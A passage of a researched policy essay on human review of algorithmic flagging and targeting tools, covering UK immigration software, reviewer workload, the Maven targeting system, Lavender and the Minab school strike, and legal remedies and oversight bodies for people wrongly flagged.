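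Neither side has published the figures that would help most. IPIC records whether staff accepted, rejected or paused each recommendation, and managers can produce reports on up to six months of activity. The Home Office could probably publish the acceptance rate for each type of action without revealing how to avoid enforcement. It should also find out what caseworkers consult when they review a recommendation. Privacy International says immigration records have listed thousands of people with the wrong name, photograph or status. A caseworker who checks a recommendation against the same record will see the same mistake.

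A related Home Office tool restricted its reviewers more directly. It calculated a "harm score" for migrants with GPS ankle tags, and the score set the minimum time before they could switch to a handheld tracker. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, reviewers could only accept or reject the tool's recommendation. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because it lacked evidence that the tool saved work. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter that mentions a recommendation from an automated tool.

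### What ten minutes per flag costs

Green told the Financial Times that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule", according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Before buying a tool, an agency can calculate whether its own reviewers will be short of time.

The invented search of 50 million travellers produced 50,450 flags. At ten minutes each, they take about 8,400 hours to review. A full-time employee works roughly 1,700 hours a year, so the agency needs five people. At one minute each, the flags take about 840 hours, or half of one person's year. (Reports of even shorter reviews for Lavender, an Israeli military tool, were probably wrong, according to Kahn and colleagues.)

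The saving disappears if hurried reviewers make more mistakes. In the table, reviewers with ten minutes can do the independent check described earlier, but those with one minute can only reread the booking, so they repeat half of the tool's mistakes. An officer then spends one hour following up each confirmed flag.

| | Ten minutes per flag | One minute per flag |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 8,400 hours | 840 hours |
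| Full-time reviewers | 5 | 0.5 |
| Real targets confirmed | 405 | 405 |
| Innocent travellers confirmed | 500 | 25,000 |
| Follow-up time | 905 hours | 25,405 hours |
| Total staff time | About 9,300 hours | About 26,200 hours |

On these assumptions, the agency saves more than 7,500 hours of review but spends an extra 24,500 hours on follow-up. The review budget looks better because the burden has shifted to border officers and 24,500 more innocent people.

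Hurried reviewers could also make the opposite mistake and reject flags that are correct. Only about one flag in 112 is a real target, so a reviewer who rejected every flag without reading it would be right 99 per cent of the time. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Volunteers searched for tools in images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

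Even five reviewers would be too few in practice. If flights arrive day and night, five people are just enough to keep one reviewer on duty at all times, and whoever is on duty would be busy 96 per cent of the time. Whenever several flights landed together, flags would pile up and the reviewer would have to rush.

An agency that can afford only one reviewer should reduce the number of flags rather than the time spent on each. One person can properly examine about 10,000 flags a year. The agency could raise the threshold until the tool produces that many, or search only the routes for which it has specific information. It will miss more targets, but it will have made that trade-off knowingly.

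### Detecting empty review

Time per case is the easiest thing to measure. If the log shows that reviewers confirm most flags within ten seconds, they cannot have consulted anything else. An average can hide this, because a few cases left open over lunch will raise it. A short review is also not always a bad one, since an expert may recognise the nurse in thirty seconds. A more useful check is whether reviewers take longer over difficult cases and open a second source before they confirm a flag.

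The rate at which reviewers disagree with a tool means little without an estimate of how often the tool is wrong. In the invented search, reviewers should reject about 99 per cent of flags, so someone who rejected half would be doing badly, even if they seemed independent. The rate also doesn't show whether reviewers reject the right flags. If 100 out of 1,000 flags are wrong, a reviewer who rejects exactly those 100 and one who rejects 100 at random both disagree with the tool 10 per cent of the time, but the second catches only about 10 of the wrong flags and dismisses about 90 real targets. A target for disagreement would encourage the second kind of reviewer, so the Home Office is right not to set one.

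Planting invented cases among real ones tests reviewers more directly. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. An agency could add invented travellers whose bookings look suspicious, some of whom a second source clears and others whom it identifies as real targets. The agency must remove these cases before anyone acts on them. Reviewers will do better on the test than in their normal work if they can recognise the planted cases, or if so many are planted that real targets no longer seem rare. Small tests are also imprecise. A reviewer who gets 27 out of 30 planted cases right could easily have a true accuracy rate anywhere from about 73 to 98 per cent.

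The agency should also find out what happened after reviewers rejected a flag. With ten-minute reviews, they would reject about 49,500 flags, including 45 real targets, so a random sample of 1,000 rejections would contain only about one real target. As with targets the tool misses, a better test is to check whether reviewers had dismissed people the agency later caught by other means. Managers should judge those dismissals by what the reviewer could have known at the time, so that fear of blame does not lead reviewers to confirm every flag.

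A second reviewer could examine one flag in five without knowing what the first decided. That would take about 1,700 hours a year, so the agency would need a sixth member of staff. Frequent disagreement would suggest that the criteria are unclear or that one reviewer is not reading the files. But two reviewers who both defer to the software will also agree with each other, so the agency should mix in some travellers the software never flagged, without telling the reviewers which ones they are.

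## When the action is a military strike

Armed forces, like police forces, use software to rank known targets and search for new ones. But a military mistake can kill people, and no later review can undo that. The EU's AI Act excludes purely military AI, and the American memo M-25-21 excludes national security systems, so the main limits come from the law of war and each military's own policy.

### From sensor to strike

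The best-documented tool is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, uses public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents to reconstruct how the system works.

Maven first puts the drone's video on a single map with data from other sources, such as satellites, radar and intercepted communications. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. A computer-vision model, which recognises objects in images, then finds the launcher and draws a yellow box around it. An analyst can confirm or correct the label.

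An officer who thinks the launcher is worth attacking nominates it as a target. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), officers can also start with a type of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and have the system list them and rank them by strategic importance. Language models can summarise intelligence reports and suggest courses of action.

Another algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit the launcher, and officers compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. A commander orders the attack in the same program and watches the result. Maven can then take in the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

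The yellow box means only that something looks like a launcher or a truck. It does not show who is in the truck, and the label may be wrong. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán*, a Spanish version of a Military Times article, cites specialists who say that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The first models did much worse in unfamiliar terrain. Current ones may well do better, but a single accuracy figure does not show how many harmless objects the software labels as military.

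A raid in Syria in October 2019 shows the difference between detecting something and identifying it. While American special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven correctly detected the vehicle, but if Barakat's account is true, the commander made a fatal mistake about the people inside it in the middle of a raid.

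### What the rules cover

Some weapons select and attack targets by themselves. For example, a drone may circle an area and dive on any radar that switches on. Its operator decides where and when to launch it, but not which radar it hits. With Maven, a person picks the target and orders the strike.

The Pentagon's main policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, depends on this distinction. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive permits these weapons but requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

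If an operator selects each target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and generally needs no senior approval, even when software finds and ranks the candidates. The 2023 directive therefore does little to restrict a tool like Maven as long as a person chooses each target, however quickly. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, so the directive may no longer be current.

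Congress may narrow the gap. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, reports that a House committee's defence bill for 2027 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that materially influences target development or recommends attacks.

International talks have left a similar gap. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Even a strict treaty might not affect Maven. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian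 Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's research, explains that the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target.

The law of war applies whatever tool an army uses. Under the duty of distinction, armies may attack fighters and military objectives but not civilians or civilian buildings. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. They must also not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out these duties in most detail, but it accepts the basic ones as customary law. Since a 2023 revision, the Pentagon's law of war manual has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless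 the available information indicates otherwise.

That presumption is little help when the information is wrong. If a database lists a school as a barracks, a commander who trusts the database will see no reason for doubt. The duty to verify then matters more, and how much checking is feasible depends on the target. A crew that has spotted a launcher preparing to fire may have only minutes to check, while a building stays in place and so allows more time.

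### Maven from 2017 to 2026

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. The journalist Katrina Manson, whose 2026 book *Project Maven* is a main source for both CSIS and Shabibi, says the software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Yet according to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, the military did not publicly link Maven to particular strikes until February 2024, after attacking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

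By then Maven had grown from a detection tool into a system for planning attacks. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Maven gained a language model, Anthropic's Claude, in late 2024, though the company and the Pentagon have since fallen out over limits on its use. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025, as Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes.

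On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a "program of record", a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. It was the tenth day of a war in which the military was already relying on the software. The department asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in 2027.

### Counting the targets in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. The opinion article on a stop rule states that Maven supported almost all of "the 13,500 U.S. strikes in Iran", citing a Reuters report of 20 March.

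That report is too early to be the source of the total. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth impressed with Centcom troops, 'wartime speed' during Epic Fury* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the military had struck more than 11,000 targets in 30 days, a period that ended about ten days after the Reuters report. The firmest total is the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to Klare. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley gives the figure as 13,000. A total of 13,500 is compatible with "more than 13,000", but neither official statement contains it. Both statements count targets, not strikes, and one target may take several missiles.

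The totals also do not show what the software did. Stanley said the campaign "leveraged" Maven to conduct strike missions across the whole battle space. That could describe a strike on a target that a model found, or one in which an officer used the map to assign an aircraft to a site that analysts had listed years earlier. The Pentagon disclosed that classified use of Maven rose 89 per cent from one month to the next, but that figure does not measure accuracy. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

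### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's research is one of the few attempts to find out whether Maven's arrival affected civilians. Airwars published it with The Intercept, where it was titled *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. Airwars keeps records of alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi compared the two years before Maven reached an airbase there in December 2017 with the two years after, using the lowest documented number of civilian deaths. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which deaths per strike can be calculated.

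| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a higher death toll per strike. The evidence that strikes became more dangerous to civilians is weaker, because the proportions in the last row amount to only about nine strikes before and a little over 30 after. With so few strikes, the difference between the proportions could easily be due to chance.

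A bigger difficulty is that American policy also changed in 2017. Strikes in Somalia had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. That year President Trump designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges that these factors contributed. Amnesty International dates the surge in strikes to April 2017, eight months before Maven arrived, so Maven cannot have started it, although it may have helped to sustain it. A fairer test would compare April to November 2017, when the looser rules applied without Maven, with the same months of 2018.

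The records have also changed. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that Airwars had counted between 71 and 139 civilians killed in Somalia since 2007, while the military admitted to two. The minimum for Shabibi's four years alone is 104, so Airwars has evidently added or reassessed cases since then. If it found more new cases from the later years than from the earlier ones, the rise may partly reflect better research. An analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, warns that people who use this data without caveats can misjudge the trend in American strikes.

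The study therefore does not show that Maven caused more civilian deaths. It is better evidence against the claim that Maven made attacks safer, because Shabibi found no sign of this in Somalia. A proper test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar ones that did not, but the military rarely discloses which strikes used it.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials put the dead at 168 or more, over 100 of them under 12, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). O'Connor gives a lower figure of 156 civilians, including 120 children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside its perimeter, but satellite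 images show that a wall separated the two by 2016.

Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to preliminary findings reported by the New York Times and quoted by Futurism. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen and the military's systems did not share the information.

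Accounts of the software's role conflict. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or data-crunching programs were to blame. The newspaper also said Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. Officials told the newspaper that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and Semafor's sources agreed in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. But The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare calls AI's role unclear, yet also writes that the school ended up on "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision".

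On this evidence, the false belief that the building was military probably came from old records rather than a model misreading an image. Outsiders do not know whether Maven put the site on a list, how highly it ranked the site, or how long anyone looked before approving the attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November.

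Even if people made mistakes, the software may also have been at fault. The military bought Maven to bring scattered information together, yet a relevant note did not reach the people who needed it. If Maven handled the target, it either lacked access to the note or had access and did not display it. If it lacked access, the military would need to connect another database. Otherwise, the military would need to change what officers see before they approve a target.

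More time by itself might not have saved the school. Semafor points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with older ones. They needed an independent source, as a border officer does when checking a flagged traveller. They had a fair chance to use one, because the building was a fixed target and the US government chose when to start the war.

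### Lavender

The best-known allegations of hurried review concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a machine-learning system that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample of several hundred, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let staff adopt its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

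If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 had no such affiliation. The real number could be higher. One source told Abraham that the developers had counted civil-defence workers as Hamas operatives when training the system. If the check used the same loose definition, it would have counted some civilians as correct results.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine every target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The two accounts may overlap, since a database can store a score.

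The allegation is serious but unproven. Abraham's sources are anonymous, and the army has published neither the list nor the sample check. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports of such short reviews.

Lack of staff would be a poor excuse for such short reviews if it is true. Reviewing 37,000 names for twenty seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take roughly 6,200 hours, which 40 officers could complete in a month.

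### Fewer mistakes or faster ones

Supporters of targeting software argue that it can spare civilians. Stanley says that people and machines both make mistakes on their own, and that a good team of the two can drastically reduce them. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The argument has some basis. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, recalled that staff once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and only 3 per cent analysing it. Software that gathers data faster could give them more time to think, and a map that shows a clinic beside a launcher could lead them to call off a strike.

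How long staff spend analysing each target depends on what commanders do with the time software saves. Suppose each target takes 100 hours of staff work, with 97 spent gathering information and three analysing it, the split Cukor described. If software cuts the gathering to 10 hours, the same staff can handle more than seven times as many targets and still analyse each for three hours. But the 18th Airborne Corps matched the Iraq cell with about a hundredth of the staff. If it handled as many targets in the same time, it had about one hour of staff time for each, a third of what analysis alone used to take.

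This is only an illustration, because Cukor's percentages are a rough recollection and the two cells may have divided their work differently. Still, it is a reason to ask for evidence when CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. The exercise result covers speed and staffing but does not show how many of the targets were wrong.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, says that humans will always make the final decision and that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, RTÉ reports. Critics doubt that the human decision means much if AI works that fast. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may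 move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The commission's witness list, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), includes Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch but nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir.

One of the witnesses, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, later told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence behind a target is "exceedingly small." He added that a design flaw can have outsized effects because software does so much of the analysis that turns intelligence into recommendations. Experiments on automation bias make his concern plausible.

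The pace of strikes does not prove it, however. Thirteen thousand targets in 38 days is about 340 a day, but analysts may have prepared many of them long before the war. A better measure is how long somebody spent verifying each target and how recently they did it. The risk probably grows as a campaign goes on and staff need new targets. O'Connor cites an Axios report that Cooper had told Washington by July that the list in Iran was mostly exhausted. The targets left on a ranked list tend to be weaker, so commanders who tried to keep up the pace would turn to more doubtful ones.

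Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies existing tasks can speed up these errors. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

A military could ask for several safeguards. The approval screen could show when someone last verified what a building was used for. Software could compare old and new satellite images of every fixed target, and block approval if no analyst had checked the record within the past year. For a site like the one in Minab, that requirement would have forced an analyst to recheck a record that did not reflect a change visible from space for about a decade. It would not delay an attack on a launcher that is about to fire.

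The military should also record what Maven contributed to each strike and follow up reports of civilian harm, so that it can make the comparison Shabibi could not. The stop-rule article goes further and proposes that credible evidence of grave civilian harm should suspend a system in comparable missions until independent reviewers have examined the data and the approval process. A complete suspension could backfire if officers went back to slower tools that relied on the same old records. Suspending attacks on fixed targets until analysts have verified them again would more directly address the failure investigators have reported in Minab.

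## Assigning responsibility and giving people a remedy

Suppose a tool flags a nurse because her weekend border crossings resemble a drug courier's. Only about one in a hundred of the tool's flags is right. The police stop her, keep her by the road for an hour, search her car and find nothing. She wants to know who is responsible for the stop and what she can do about it.

### Who could answer for one stop

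Many people contributed to that hour, and the ones with the most influence over it did not have the most information.

| | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | A message said her car was "linked to drug trafficking" | Whether to stop and search her, and for how long |
| Supervisor | Lowering the threshold would double the number of flags | The threshold and the wording of messages to patrols |
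| Agency | The supplier's test results, which came from ordinary motorists | Whether to buy the tool, where to use it and whether to follow up its flags |
| Supplier | The model had learned from 40 couriers, most of them in two networks | The design, the tests and what it told the agency |
| Legislature | Police used such tools, but nobody reported how often they were wrong | What police may search and whom they must tell |

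None of the people listed in the table knew that 99 out of every 100 flags were wrong, although the agency could have found out by following up a sample of them.

In England, police need reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is carrying drugs before they search her. In a 1996 case about an arrest in Northern Ireland, the House of Lords held that the arresting officer must have reasonable grounds for suspicion in his own mind, so an order from a superior is not enough. But he may rely on what he heard at a briefing, even if it later proves wrong. If courts treat searches the same way, telling an officer that a car is "linked to drug trafficking" might just be enough, whereas telling him "the software flagged this car, and it is usually wrong" would not be. The search could then be lawful only because the message to the officer omitted that the software is usually wrong.

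If the stop was unlawful, the nurse can sue the chief constable, who is liable for wrongs that officers commit on duty. She doesn't have to work out which officer was at fault. If the stop was lawful, she will probably get nothing.

An American driver would have a harder time getting a remedy. She could sue the local officer, but he is immune unless he violated a clearly established right. His county is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. If the tip came from the Border Patrol, she would have almost no chance of getting damages from the agents behind it, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let an innkeeper sue a Border Patrol agent for damages under the Constitution. She could sue the federal government under a separate law, but that law excludes claims over many policy choices, possibly including where to set a threshold.

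### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control it. The makers and operators of a machine that learns may be unable to do either, so it would be unjust to blame them, and there is nobody else to blame. Brendan Horsley, New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence and security, raises a practical version of this problem in *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (2024). He warns that a person harmed by a state action may have a claim to redress when no human is directly responsible. Liability might then fall on nearby decision-makers who had no influence over the algorithm, or it might be hard to settle.

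The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already described the first of those outcomes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in automated systems the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the operators' panel had led them to believe that a valve was shut when it was stuck open, but many accounts blamed them for the accident.

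A crash in Arizona fits her argument, though not perfectly. In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for criminally charging the company but did charge the backup driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been streaming a television programme, so she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own software was driving.

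Lawyers can reply that there is no gap, because the law holds institutions responsible whatever tools their staff use. The chief constable's liability is an example. In war, states are responsible for what their armed forces do, and commanders are responsible for crimes by subordinates if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them.

This reply is correct, but command responsibility covers crimes, and an honest mistake based on old records may not be a crime. Even when the law makes a state responsible, the victims may have no court to go to. The families of the children killed in Minab could hardly sue in the United States, because the law that allows claims against the federal government excludes those arising from its forces' combat activities in wartime or from injuries in foreign countries.

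Matthias's argument does not fit the nurse's case well. It was predictable that somebody like her would be stopped, and the stop followed from choices by people the agency could name. Elish's argument fits better, because an internal inquiry would start with the officer who filled in the search form and might never reach the supervisor. But Elish's cases show how blame can shift, not how often it does, and sometimes it falls on the institution. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 in 2024 after its police arrested him because of a false face-recognition match, and it agreed to stop making arrests based on face-recognition matches alone.

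An agency can prevent most of the problem by informing the people who have control. Whoever sets a threshold should sign an estimate of how many flags will be wrong, and the message to patrols should include that figure. The supervisor could not then claim not to have known, and the officer would have a reason to let the nurse drive on.

### People who are ranked but never stopped

Now suppose no patrol stops the nurse, but the tool ranks her 300th on a list, an analyst reads her file, and police cameras record her car for the next year. She may have less protection than if officers had searched her, because most of the rights she could use apply only if there has been a decision about her. The UK's four safeguards and article 11 of the EU's police directive, for example, apply only to significant, solely automated decisions. She also doesn't know the list exists, so she has no reason to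 complain.

If someone asks the police in Britain for the data held about them, the police can withhold it to protect an investigation, and their reply need not reveal whether they have withheld anything. In the United States, federal law enforcement agencies can exempt many of their files from the access rights in the Privacy Act of 1974. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents.

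American courts also require proof of an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Secrecy also hindered Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who sued alongside Ahmad Zaidan, the Al Jazeera journalist in the SKYNET slides. Kareem said he had survived five air strikes in Syria and believed he was on a kill list. A judge let his claim proceed in 2018 but dismissed it the next year after the government invoked state secrets. An appeals court then held that he had not plausibly shown that the strikes were American or aimed at him.

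German constitutional law avoids part of this problem by treating the analysis itself as an interference, so the people who challenged the police laws in Hesse and Hamburg did not have to prove that the software had ever searched for them. But they could challenge only the laws themselves, and people cannot learn from such a ruling whether their own names are on a list.

People often learn by accident that a tool was used in their case. Williams found out because, by his account, a detective looked at the photographs and said the computer must have got it wrong.

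### The right to an explanation

EU law offers more to people whom a company has turned down. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer could not afford it. In February 2025, the Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data (case C-203/22). The explanation must be intelligible, so handing over a complex formula is not enough. Saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a data protection authority or court, which decides what the customer may see.

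That kind of explanation would help the nurse. If the police told her that the tool would not have flagged her if she crossed the border only once a month, she could explain why she crosses every week. But this ruling, like the SCHUFA ruling, interprets the GDPR, and the police directive has no equivalent right. The directive's preamble mentions an explanation of the decision reached after human review, but a preamble does not create a right. The ruling also applies only to automated decisions, so it would not help someone who is only on a list. The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation when an agency relies on a high-risk tool, but this too requires a decision with a serious effect, and national law can restrict it.

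The police also have a better reason for secrecy than a credit agency does, because couriers could use an explanation to avoid detection. That is a reason to limit explanations, but it does not rule out the procedure the Court chose for trade secrets, in which an independent body sees the material first. EU law already has a similar procedure for police files, which lets a person who is refused access ask a data protection authority to check the file. The Court held in November 2023 that the person must be able to challenge the authority's conclusion in court.

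Sometimes the agency cannot explain the tool either. Horsley notes that commercial software may contain proprietary information that the supplier will not disclose to the agency. An agency should settle what the supplier will disclose before it signs the contract, because it will have little leverage afterwards.

### Records for a later reviewer

In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, because she was on the US no-fly list. She sued, and the government resisted for years, partly by invoking state secrets. In 2014 a judge found that an FBI agent had misread a form and ticked the wrong boxes. No algorithm was involved, but the case shows why records matter. The judge could trace the mistake because the form still existed and the agent could testify about it. A tool that recalculates its scores every night leaves no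 such record unless the agency sets it up to do so.

For the nurse's stop, a reviewer would need the following.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The data used, with dates | Whether the tool had her weekend crossings but not the earlier search that found nothing |
| The version of the model or rules | Whether the supplier has since changed how the tool treats regular travellers |
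| Her score | How narrowly she qualified for a flag |
| The threshold, and who set it | Whether she would have escaped a flag before the supervisor lowered it |
| What the human reviewer saw | Whether the customs record was on the screen |
| The reviewer's reasons | Whether anyone considered an innocent explanation |
| The outcome | That officers found nothing, which the next reviewer should know |

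A score is of little use without the version of the algorithm that produced it, because the same journeys may score differently after an update. The agency should keep old versions in working order, which Chicago's police could not have done without a copy of their own algorithm. It should also save what the reviewer saw, because the same screen may show newer data a year later.

Keeping these records conflicts with deleting flags once staff have cleared someone. The best compromise is to remove the flag from the systems officers use, move the record to a locked file and set a fixed date for destroying it. Only auditors, courts and people handling a complaint from the person flagged should be able to open the file.

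British law has recently moved the other way. Police systems must still log who looks up or discloses personal data, but the 2025 data act removed the requirement to log the justification. The government argued that an officer who misuses data is unlikely to record the real reason. That is probably true, but most wrongful stops don't involve a dishonest officer, and an honest note would help explain why somebody opened the nurse's file.

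### What outside bodies can inspect

People who cannot see their own files have to rely on an outsider who can. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who resembles the inspectors-general in Australia and New Zealand, oversees covert powers such as phone tapping. Judges in his office must approve the most intrusive warrants, and agencies must give his inspectors any documents they need. He must tell a person about a serious error if that is in the public interest. But an error counts as serious only if it caused significant prejudice or harm. A breach of human rights is not enough by itself, and an error that led police to wrongly stop someone at the roadside for an hour might not qualify.

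The Investigatory Powers Tribunal can do more for an individual. It hears complaints about the intelligence services and covert surveillance, charges nothing, examines secret evidence, and can order compensation or the destruction of records. A complainant must show that her circumstances put her at risk of surveillance, but she doesn't have to prove that it happened. If she loses, the tribunal usually says only that it has made no determination in her favour, so she won't know whether the agency did nothing or did something lawful. Neither body would normally examine a ranking that a police force compiled from its own crime reports, such as London's V100 list, because that is mainly a matter for the ICO.

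New Zealand's inspector-general can investigate any activity of the country's two intelligence agencies and publish what security allows, but they do not have to follow his recommendations. Horsley (2026), in *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*, reports that both agencies have been cautious. They have used AI for tasks such as triaging large amounts of data for human analysts, but have not let it make decisions or relied on its outputs to make them. Horsley found this reassuring, though triage still determines whom the analysts look at.

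Horsley also found that the agencies' guidance on AI was spread across their document systems, and he wants an authoritative, up-to-date source of information on each tool. An earlier inquiry into the GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, shows what can happen without one. The agency had hosted a foreign partner's system for several years without telling its minister. Cheng (2024) reports that Horsley criticised its record-keeping and found that the agency could not see what the system was helping to enable, including military targets. The agency therefore did not know whether it had contributed to strikes, and full access to its files would not let an inspector find out if the records were never made.

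The American equivalent, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, reviews counter-terrorism programmes and can obtain secret files from federal agencies. It does not decide individual complaints, and a tool for catching drug couriers or finding people to deport would mostly fall outside its remit. It has also been weakened since early 2025, when President Trump fired its Democratic members. According to The Record, this left one Republican on a board designed for five. The board could no longer open or close projects, though its staff could continue work it had already approved.

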